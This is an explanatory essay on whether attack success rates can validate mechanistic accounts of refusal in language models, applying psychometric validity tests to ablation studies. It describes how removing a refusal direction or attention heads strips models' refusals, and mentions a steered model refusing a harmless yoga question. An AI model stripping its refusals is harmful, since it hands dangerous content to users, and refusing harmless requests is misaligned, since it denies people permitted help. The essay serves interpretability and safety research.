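# Whether attack success scores can validate mechanistic explanations of refusal in language models

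## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what an attack success score measures

Companies train their chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. This training doesn't specify how the model should produce the refusal internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how models produce their behavior by studying their internal computations as well as their inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation of refusal is a claim that a specific internal part of the model produces refusals in a specific way.

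Researchers usually check such a claim by disabling the part, giving the altered model a list of harmful requests, and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which a judge rules that the model gave the harmful content. ASR comes from a different line of work. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used it to rate attacks on neural networks and later to rate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. ASR comes close to measuring what researchers want to know about a jailbreak, but how far it can support a claim about a model's internal workings is a separate question.

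### Directions, heads, neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for its value after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

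Attention heads produce the attention output and mostly carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything the components have written so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets us ask how much each component contributed.

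A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can represent a concept. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A refusal direction is one that makes the model refuse less when removed and more when added. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts are directions a useful approximation with known exceptions. Single neurons could also serve as units of explanation, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is called an SAE feature and ideally corresponds to one concept. A circuit is a larger structure, a subset of the model's components and connections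 that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour.

Some of these claims are more specific than others. Reporting a refusal direction doesn't require identifying the heads that write it, but claiming a circuit does. A circuit claim therefore needs tests of the connections as well as the parts, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

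### Ablation, steering, and the words "necessary" and "sufficient"

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model while it runs. A researcher can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or remove the residual stream's component along one direction. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push behaviour one way. Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, so that any change in the output comes from the difference between the two prompts.

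The best-known claim about refusal rests on ablation and steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that removing one direction from each of 13 chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

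Interpretability researchers use "necessary" and "sufficient" in a weaker sense than in ordinary logic. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this sense as "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore" a behaviour, and shows with a toy example that neither property implies the other. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both fire. Breaking A alone stops C, so A looks necessary, but repairing A alone in a broken model does not restore C. Now suppose C fires if either A or B does. Breaking A alone does not stop C, so A looks dispensable, but repairing A alone in a broken model restores C. A real model can contain both arrangements.

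Barez and colleagues turn the two words into scores. Let M be the model's performance on a behaviour, here its refusal rate on harmful requests:

necessity = 1 − M(part ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything except the part ablated) / M(intact model)

This kind of sufficiency is much more demanding than the one Arditi and colleagues tested. They added a direction to an otherwise intact model, which still had all the components that turn the direction into a refusal. A part could easily pass that test and fail badly with everything else switched off. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that if changing a part changes behaviour, the researcher has found one way to control the behaviour. Other ways may work just as well, so the result doesn't show that the part is necessary or unique.

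### What goes into the score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break ASR down into its working parts. There is a set of n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ. There is a model L with settings φ, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and the rule for choosing each next word. The model returns a response to each request, a judge J gives the response a 1 or a 0, and someone averages:

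ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(Pᵢ; φ) ; Pᵢ )

They wrote this breakdown for attacks that work through prompts and excluded attacks that need access to a model's weights. An ablation needs that access, but the breakdown still applies if the researcher runs the whole pipeline twice, once with the part working and once with it disabled, and measures the difference.

Anything in the formula can change the ASR. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B, ASR on the same requests was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Both figures are correct, but they give very different answers to how much of this model's refusal depends on the direction. ASR also depends on the baseline, the rate of unsafe responses without an attack. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, this baseline was 11.08%, more than half of the 18.65% measured under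 attack.

Attack success scores also depend on what the judge counts as success. Maple and colleagues found that studies use the word for three different things: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or its answer fulfils the harmful purpose of the request. Each is harder to meet than the one before. A model that doesn't refuse can still lecture the user or change the subject, and one that attempts the task can produce something too vague or too wrong to be useful. A fourth outcome, incoherent text, is neither a refusal nor an answer. It matters especially after an ablation, which may damage the model.

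A crude judge counts the fourth outcome as one of the others. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a screen that looks for typical refusal phrases and counts an empty output as non-refusal. The paper includes the caveat that the screen "does not establish harmful compliance". In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by having their judges sort answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. Some answers are still hard to classify, because a response can condemn the request and then supply working instructions. For this reason, Maple and colleagues score a response's attitude to the harm separately from the practical help it gives.

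A large drop in refusal can come with only a small rise in scores that also reflect how harmful the answers are. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating 0.1% of MLP activations cut refusal in four Llama models by 37 to 68 percentage points but raised their scores on such a rubric by only 6% on average. The same treatment raised the scores of four Qwen models by 31%.

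### From a rise in the score to a claim about the part

An invented example will help. A team believes that one attention head, H, produces refusal in some chat model. It collects 100 harmful requests. With H working, the model refuses 98 of them, and the judge marks 2 answers as successes. The team ablates H and tries again. Now the model refuses 25 requests, the judge marks 60 answers as successes, and the remaining 15 are evasive or garbled. ASR has gone from 2% to 60%. (Refusal fell by 73 points, more than the 58 by which ASR rose. The necessity score, computed on refusals, is 1 − 25/98, or about 0.74.) The team's reasoning runs as follows:

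1. Suppose H produces refusal.
2. Then disabling H should raise ASR.
3. The team disabled H, and ASR rose from 2% to 60%.
4. So H produces refusal.

As a deduction this is invalid. Logicians call it affirming the consequent: wet streets do not prove rain, because a street-cleaning lorry wets them too. As evidence it is respectable, and most of science runs on it. The prediction could have failed and did not, which ought to raise anyone's confidence in step 1. The amount depends on how likely the rise would have been if the claim were false:

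odds after = odds before × (chance of the rise if H produces refusal) / (chance of the rise if it does not)

Suppose the team starts at even odds and would expect the 58-point rise with probability 0.9 if its claim is right. If half the heads in the model would have given a similar result, the chance of the rise under a false claim might be about 0.6. The odds would then grow by a factor of 1.5, and confidence would move from 50% to 60%. If that chance were 0.05, the odds would grow by a factor of 18, and confidence would reach about 95%. Follow-up experiments are useful because they show whether the rise is weak or strong evidence.

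The simplest rival explanation is general damage, since refusal may be fragile enough that disturbing any part of the network weakens it. A matched random control tests this by applying the same intervention to a randomly chosen part of equal size or strength. If the team ablates twenty random heads one at a time and ASR stays between 1% and 4%, it can set this explanation aside. If ASR typically lands near 45%, most of the rise is not specific to H. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports both kinds of result. In Qwen 3 1.7B, removing random directions raised ASR from 0.22 to 0.45. In the 8B and 14B models of the same family, removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate.

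Fluent answers do not rule out damage, because the damage may affect behavior that harmful requests don't test. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed, using decision tasks that contained nothing to refuse. The ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions, but the altered models still decided differently, with a shift in optimism in both model families. Ablating a head removes the information it supplies, but the value that replaces its output can also feed misleading information into the rest of the network, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing. If the rise in ASR shrinks substantially when the team replaces the head's output with a less disruptive value than zero, spoofing caused part of the rise.

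The answers may also have been harmless, and the judge may have marked 60 successes because 60 answers began cheerfully. To check this, people who know the subject can read the 60 answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If they find usable harmful content in 55, the judge was about right, but if they find it in only 12, there is much less for H to explain.

Even if the rise survives all this, it may be wrong to credit H with refusal, since refusing takes several steps. The model has to register that a request is harmful and later turn that into a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines one multilingual model in which harmful and harmless requests differ most clearly around layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing up to layer 18 and points in an almost unrelated direction. Damage at either stage could raise ASR. So H might carry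 recognition of harm, in which case "refusal head" is a misnomer, or it might only pass on a signal that other heads produced. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about their own direction, which they say could represent "harm" or "danger".

The team has to look inside the model again to separate these possibilities. Cao and colleagues did this for 138 models that had been trained further on harmless data, which can weaken refusal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, and then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as it had in the original models, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. But just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 0.38 of the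 original separation. Cao and colleagues could not have distinguished lost recognition from weaker refusing using refusal rates alone. The team could run the same kind of probe with H ablated. Cao and colleagues caution, however, that a probe shows what information the activations carry, which the model may not use.

The ablated model still refuses 25 requests, so something other than H can produce a refusal. If ablating a second head alone gives an ASR of 50%, and ablating both gives 97%, then H is one contributor among at least two. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that finding a direction that steers refusal does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal. Such redundancy can also make a true claim look false. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, and cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the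 lost effect. Step 2 of the team's argument is therefore shaky as well, because an ASR that stays at 2% would not rule out H's involvement. An edit can also make an idle part look like the mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recounts a case where this happened because the edit changed a model's answers through a route the model had not previously used.

Finally, the 100 requests may be unrepresentative. If 50 of the 58 extra successes are requests for insulting articles about public figures, the team has learnt about that kind of request but very little about weapons or fraud. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the range of prompts tested, and the same caution applies to ablation. Testing new requests from another source, with a separate ASR for each type of harm, would show whether H matters across different types of harm.

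### Reliability and validity

The terms "reliable" and "valid", from measurement theory, help to separate these problems. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately silly example, in which a response counts as bad behaviour if it contains the word "hibiscus". The score would be reliable, because any two judges would agree on every case, but it would not be a valid measure of safety.

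Unreliability is the easier of the two to deal with. If the true rate is 60%, samples of 100 requests will mostly give figures between 50% and 70%, so a second team that reports 66% has not contradicted the first. More requests narrow the range. Disagreement between judges also adds noise, and the amount can depend on what they are judging. When nine people rated the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, 0.63 on how much practical help it gave, and 0.54 on how far it treated the harm as acceptable.

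Testing more requests will not make an invalid ASR valid. An ASR needs two kinds of validity here. It must track harmful compliance, and the change in it must track the role of the part. Even if a flawless judge confirmed all 60 harmful answers in the team's experiment, general damage could have caused every one of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an intervention result, where somebody changes something and records what follows, and a mechanistic account, which also explains how the change acts and survives competing tests. By this distinction, the team's 60% is an intervention result. Psychologists, who have long measured things they cannot observe directly, test for both kinds of validity by checking whether different methods agree about one trait and can still distinguish it from other traits.

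## Two tests from psychometrics: agreement across methods and invariance across groups

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) Readers can accept that correlation without a theory, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Similarly, a rise in ASR after ablating a head needs more evidence before it counts as a measure of that head's role in refusal.

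Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to place each construct in a network of predicted relations with other constructs and with observations. They also warned that failed predictions are hard to interpret. If two tests of the same construct do not correlate, the fault could lie in either test or in the construct itself.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave researchers a procedure. They treated every score as a mixture of the trait it should measure and the method that produced it. When a teacher rates a pupil's honesty, the rating also reflects how much the teacher likes the pupil, and the same liking affects the rating for courtesy. To separate trait from method, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods each and puts all the correlations into one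 table, the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. It has four kinds of entry:

- Same trait, same method: the reliability of a single measure.
- Same trait, different methods: the evidence for convergent validity.
- Different traits, same method: any real link between the traits, plus whatever the shared method adds.
- Different traits, different methods: any real link between the traits, plus whatever the two methods still have in common.

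Campbell and Fiske looked for four things. Correlations for the same trait across methods should be well above zero. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which sounds trivial but often fails in practice. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. The usual summary is:

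same trait, different methods > different traits, same method > different traits, different methods

Campbell and Fiske used the gap between the two kinds of correlation in the second inequality to estimate how much the method contributes, but they did not make that inequality one of their conditions. An ideal method would leave no gap.

Most of the published data they reviewed did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by correlating too well with tests of other traits. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, generally less than they did with parts of a test of mental alertness, so the data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

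The methods have to be very different. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with a continuum in between.

### A matrix for refusal

Suppose the team that suspects head H wants to know whether its measures can pick out refusal at all. It chooses three traits and three methods, which give nine measures:

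| Trait | Internal readout | String count | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal decision | Position along the refusal direction just before the answer begins | Refusal phrases per hundred words | Share of answers without the harmful content (1 − ASR) |
| Recognition of harm | Probe for harmful requests at the request's last token | Warning words per hundred words | Rating of how far the answer treats the request as harmful |
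| Fluency | Probability the model gives to fixed passages of ordinary prose | Share of words that do not repeat an earlier word | Rating of coherence |

The team ablates 200 heads one at a time and records how far each measure falls. Each correlation shows whether the heads that lower one measure also lower another. Here is an invented result for two of the methods, with R for refusal decision, H for recognition of harm and F for fluency. Reliabilities are in brackets, and the same-trait correlations across methods are in bold.

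| | R, internal | H, internal | F, internal | R, judge | H, judge | F, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, internal | (0.90) | | | | | |
| H, internal | 0.38 | (0.88) | | | | |
| F, internal | 0.15 | 0.12 | (0.93) | | | |
| R, judge | **0.66** | 0.27 | 0.14 | (0.85) | | |
| H, judge | 0.25 | **0.58** | 0.10 | 0.44 | (0.80) | |
| F, judge | 0.13 | 0.09 | **0.62** | 0.30 | 0.26 | (0.86) |

This matrix passes. The bold figures exceed every other correlation outside the brackets, and refusal correlates more strongly with recognition of harm than with fluency in every block. Refusal and recognition of harm correlate 0.44 when the judge scores both, but about 0.26 across methods, so the judge inflates the apparent link a little, by roughly 0.18. If head H lowers both refusal measures a lot and both fluency measures very little, the team has good reason to think that the rise in ASR reflects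 lost refusal rather than a broken model.

Now suppose another team studies a different model and compares the string count with the harm judge. These numbers are invented too:

| | R, string | H, string | F, string | R, judge | H, judge | F, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, string | (0.93) | | | | | |
| H, string | 0.76 | (0.90) | | | | |
| F, string | 0.71 | 0.69 | (0.88) | | | |
| R, judge | **0.81** | 0.74 | 0.70 | (0.91) | | |
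| H, judge | 0.75 | **0.73** | 0.68 | 0.83 | (0.89) | |
| F, judge | 0.72 | 0.69 | **0.71** | 0.80 | 0.79 | (0.90) |

The two refusal measures correlate at 0.81, higher than the first team's 0.66, but hardly any of this agreement is specific to refusal. Across the two methods, correlations average 0.75 for the same trait and 0.71 for different traits. A paper that reported only the 0.81 would wrongly seem to have confirmed its ASR by a second method.

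Answer length could produce this pattern. If ablating some heads makes the model ramble, its longer answers will contain fewer refusal phrases and warnings per hundred words and repeat more words. The judge may also find more harmful content, less caution and less coherence in a long answer. All six scores then fall together because both methods score the same text. General damage could also produce the pattern, since ablating heads the model depends on could actually lower all three traits. The team can tell the two explanations apart by adding the internal readouts, which it takes before the answer begins or from fixed passages. If the readouts barely correlate with the text scores, the shared text produced the agreement. If they fall along with the text scores, the heads probably differ mainly in how much damage their loss does.

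Method effects in language models can be very large. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with human samples on 29 psychological questionnaires. Some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite, so answers to the two sets should correlate negatively. The correlations were −0.69 to −0.82 in humans but +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in the humans'.

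### What the correlations run over

The two matrices above use heads as units, and using other units would test different claims. Correlations over prompts, with the model intact, would show whether the methods agree on which requests the model refuses. Agreement would support ASR as a measure of behaviour, but it would not identify which heads matter. Correlations over models would show whether the methods rank models alike, which is useful for choosing a safe model. But two methods could rank the models identically and still, in every model, identify different heads as important.

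In the largest published exercise of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, and in some cases a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. One benchmark's accuracy score, which should measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Desai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. Even strong agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect only differences in the models' general capability.

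Removing differences in overall level between units can change the correlations considerably. *EviDial* (2026) uses five protocols to score whether each of nine depression symptoms is assessable. Correlations between protocols for the same symptom averaged 0.738, and correlations between different symptoms within a protocol averaged 0.309. Subtracting each participant's mean changed these averages to 0.620 and −0.069, so much of the apparent link between symptoms had come from differences in participants' overall levels. The team with 200 heads could likewise subtract each head's average effect to remove general damage, but subtracting a mean itself creates negative correlations. Three unrelated traits with equal spread, for example, would end up correlated at −0.5. Keeping fluency as a separate trait is therefore safer.

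*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker contrast. It measured 26 psychological traits in 5,001 Reddit posts by two methods, one using word lists and the other using a language model to look for patterns. Across posts, the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average (range 0.01 to 0.12), and different traits correlated about as weakly. Yet within each post, the two profiles across the 26 traits correlated at 0.71 on average.

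Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same constructs with different calibrations. This is hard to accept, because a correlation ignores differences in scale and starting point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperatures correlate perfectly. The profile figure could also be high because both methods give nearly every post a similar profile, especially as some questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5 and one uses −1 to 7. The methods were also not fully independent, since GPT-4o turned both sets of features into questionnaire answers. The equivalent mistake for refusal would be to show that two methods agree that ablations hurt refusal more than fluency on average, and then to claim that they agree about which heads have this effect when ablated.

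### Measurement invariance

The matrix tests whether a score measures the right thing within one set of cases. Measurement invariance is about whether it measures that thing equally well in different groups, such as people of different nationalities, requests about fraud and requests about weapons, or Llama and Qwen models. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, takes its formal definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith. If X is the score, ξ the true level of the trait and g the group, then invariance means

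F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. Among people with the same true level y, belonging to one group or another makes no difference to the scores they tend to get.

Researchers usually test this with a factor model, in which each item on a questionnaire depends on the trait:

score on item i in group g = τ(i,g) + λ(i,g) × ξ + error

The intercept τ is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applies a sequence of tests, citing Vandenberg and Lance (2000). Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same traits in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. At each later step, the researcher forces another set of numbers to be equal across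 groups and checks whether the model fits noticeably worse.

If one clinic's scale always reads two kilograms too high, its patients' weight changes can still be compared with those at another clinic, but their average weights cannot. This is metric invariance without scalar invariance. If the scale instead reads in pounds and nobody notices, even the changes are not comparable. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found scalar invariance for its questionnaire across gender, first-generation status and type of degree, so average scores can be compared between those groups.

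For an intervention on a model, a simple counterpart is

ASR in group g = a_g + b_g × dose

The dose could be the strength of a steering vector or the fraction of a component's output that the researcher removes. The intercept a_g is the ASR of the intact model, and the slope b_g is the rise in ASR per unit of dose. Configural invariance would mean that disabling the component raises ASR in every group. Metric invariance would mean that the groups have equal slopes, and scalar invariance would mean that they have equal intercepts as well.

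The translation isn't exact. A loading is a property of the questionnaire, but b_g reflects both how far refusal in group g depends on the part and how readily a loss of refusal shows up as a success. If ablating H raises ASR by 40 points for insults but only 10 points for weapons, the model may rely on H less when it refuses requests about weapons. Or it may stop refusing equally often in both groups but know too little about weapons to give an answer that the judge would count. The equation cannot distinguish the first explanation, which is a finding about the mechanism, from the second, which is a fault in the measure. Refusal rates and internal readouts for each group would help.

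### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

ASR cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line fails near the ends. Researchers often use log-odds instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no limits. The choice can reverse a conclusion, as in this invented example:

| Type of request | Intact model | Part ablated | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2% | 12% | 10 | 1.90 |
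| Insults | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.25 |
| Crude jokes | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.69 |

The part matters most for insults when measured in percentage points, by a factor of three, but least for insults and most for weapons when measured in log-odds. If the part adds a fixed push towards refusal and the model refuses when the total push crosses a threshold, log-odds are probably the better scale for comparing mechanisms. Percentage points are better for counting how many harmful answers the ablation lets through. Researchers who claim that the part works "equally" across groups therefore need to state which scale they are using, preferably before anyone looks at the results.

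Log-odds are also unstable near a floor. If the intact model's 2% ASR on weapons is based on 100 requests, it represents two successes. With one success instead, the rise in log-odds would be 2.60, and with none it would be infinite. Testing several doses helps, because a curve shows where ASR is close to a floor or ceiling and where it can still change.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem with refusal. Copying activations between paired requests changed refusal consistently in an OLMo model, but in a Llama model the changes were erratic in size and sign. The same intervention did shift the Llama model's moral judgements consistently, so the intervention worked. But the model already refused 83–100% of the violating requests, which left almost no room for refusal to rise.

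A second case led to a false conclusion about the model. Reblitz-Richardson added reasoning that pointed towards refusal or towards compliance to the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. The refusal reasoning made the model refuse harmless requests, but the compliance reasoning changed none of seven harmful ones, so deliberation seemed to work in only one direction. However, only the harmless requests had room to move, because the harmful ones were already at the ceiling. With a stronger version of the compliance reasoning, the model complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests. The earlier result of zero out of seven was also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

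### Proposals for circuits and language models

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, brings both tests to interpretability most directly. It names no author and appears to have no accompanying paper. It divides the evidence for a circuit into five types of validity: construct (whether the named thing is a coherent concept), measurement (whether the instrument is trustworthy), internal (the causal evidence), external (generalisation) and interpretive (whether the story told about the mechanism goes beyond the evidence). The framework gives no overall score, on the grounds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest type of evidence. By the standards of the site's *The Five Validity Types*, no published circuit has passed all five. Its *Case Study* rates external validity as weak for the field's most thoroughly analysed circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in the small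 model GPT-2 that work out which name should finish a sentence.

The Mechanistic Validity page on measurement adapts the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix by treating circuits as traits and the procedures that find them as methods. Two procedures' results for the same circuit should agree more than one procedure's results for two different circuits. The page also requires one procedure's results for different circuits to agree more than different procedures' results for different circuits. A procedure with no method bias would fail this second condition, although Campbell and Fiske would have welcomed the absence of bias.

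Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* page measures agreement between two procedures by dividing the number of components both find by the number at least one finds. In its hypothetical example, one procedure finds 26 heads and another finds 24, with 20 in common, so their agreement is 20/30, or 0.67. The page treats anything above 0.6 between independent methods as strong. The GPT-2 model in the example has 144 heads, so two random sets of those sizes would share about four and score roughly 0.1, far below 0.67.

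The framework requires invariance, with at least equal loadings, before anyone compares models. It describes a full test as a substantial undertaking and offers a practical substitute, which is to subtract the score of an untrained version of each model from that model's score. Subtraction corrects for different starting points (a_g) but not for different slopes (b_g), so it cannot establish equal loadings. It is also poorly suited to refusal, because an untrained model produces noise that is neither refusal nor compliance.

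Other proposals cover language models in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses convergent and discriminant validity through a factor model of benchmark scores. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for invariance tests across models, languages, domains and settings. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) framework that sorts nine existing metrics by trait and by how the tester varies the prompt. The framework can classify metrics, but its table pairs each kind of variation with only one trait. Showing how much of a score comes from the method would require measuring several traits by the same method.

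None of these proposals supplies a full matrix for refusal that uses model components as units. There are signs that circuit measures may not converge. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports behavioural recovery, component overlap and ablation results separately because they "need not agree".

### Objections to using these tests on refusal

A matrix with three traits can distinguish refusal from only two others. Head H might carry politeness, or a general reluctance to follow instructions, and the matrix above would not reveal it. Campbell and Fiske accepted that a researcher can show that a measure differs from the other traits tested, but never that it differs from everything else. It is therefore sensible to include the most plausible rivals, even though this makes the test harder to pass. If the methods fail to converge, one or both may have failed, or refusal may not be a single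 trait. Campbell and Fiske list both possibilities.

A deeper difficulty is that a model's components are not a sample from a population. Psychologists can recruit more people, and one person's score seldom changes because another drops out. Heads in one model interact, and most may do nothing for refusal. Suppose 199 of the 200 heads produce only random noise in both refusal measures, and one head has an effect twenty times the size of the noise. That head alone would give a correlation of about 0.67, nearly the same as the 0.66 in the first matrix, even though the methods agree about no other head. The team should therefore plot the heads and recalculate the correlations without the few that have the largest effects.

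Using models as units also leaves few data points, and models from one family are not independent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes an MTMM matrix based on those 25 models. Even if all 25 were independent, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. Desai and colleagues account for the dependence within families by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals.

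Methods can also agree because they share data or biases. If all three refusal measures use the same 100 requests, an oddity in those requests affects all three, and their agreement may reflect the requests instead of the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. The team could reduce the problem by giving each method its own requests, drawn from the same source. It should also check how each method was built, because a refusal direction calculated from answers that a string count had labelled as refusals will tend to agree with that string count. Two language-model judges may share biases, so the study of 25 models used human ratings as its main criterion and did not let judges rate models from their own provider.

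Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that the requirement remains disputed in cross-cultural research, where even an established index of human values fails to meet it. The objection is somewhat persuasive for refusal too, since equal slopes for every type of harm would be surprising in any real model. But someone who drops the requirement still has to explain why a difference in ASR between two groups comes from the part rather than the baseline, the judge or the scale.

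## The single refusal direction and its multi-dimensional rival

Many researchers test explanations of refusal by disabling the proposed mechanism and counting harmful answers. They follow a procedure from Arditi and colleagues, who used it on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Others have since found different refusal directions, and whole regions of them, that give much the same ASR. The refusal direction is therefore a good case for examining how much ASR can show about a model's internal structure.

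### How Arditi and colleagues found and tested the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They looked at the few tokens that the chat format places after the user's request, just before the answer begins. At each layer and position they took the difference in means:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

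The vector r points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Each combination of layer and token position gives a separate candidate for r, so Llama-3 70B, with 80 layers and at least five positions, has at least 400 candidates.

They removed a direction by projection. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and x is an activation, then

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x is how far the activation x extends along the direction r̂. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the product is 3, and removing that component leaves (0, 4). The part of x at right angles to the direction is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues removed the component at every layer and every token, so later layers could not write the direction back. For the reverse test, they added r to the activations of harmless requests at the layer r came from.

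They then ran the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories of harm, and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 12 phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut refusals from 95% to 1% and raised unsafe answers from 3% to 85%. At least 14% of the altered model's answers were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe. Llama-3 70B, altered in the same way, gave an answer of this kind when it was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

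Two other interventions on Llama-3 8B scored nearly the same as projecting out r. With r subtracted instead, the model refused 1% of requests and answered 84% unsafely. After further training on harmful answers, which doesn't isolate a direction, it refused none and answered 92% unsafely. The interventions differed more in how well the altered model predicted harmless answers written by the original model. The prediction error was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after projection, 0.273 after further training and 0.441 after subtraction. These errors support the claim that projection is more precise than the other two interventions, a difference that ASR could not have revealed.

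### Choosing a direction by its effect on refusal

Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to choose among the candidate directions. To save time, they measured the log-odds that the model's first token would be one that typically opens a refusal, instead of generating full answers. They picked the candidate whose removal lowered the log-odds most. Adding the candidate also had to push the log-odds above zero on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might represent only the words of a refusal.

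None of the 32 requests used to choose among the 400 candidate directions appeared in the final tests. The best candidate on those 32 will have scored well partly by luck, and testing on new requests removes that advantage. But new requests do not make the final ASR independent evidence that the direction is the model's own mechanism for refusing. The direction was selected because it bypassed refusal, so a high ASR on new requests shows that it does so reliably, but the model may ordinarily refuse by a different mechanism.

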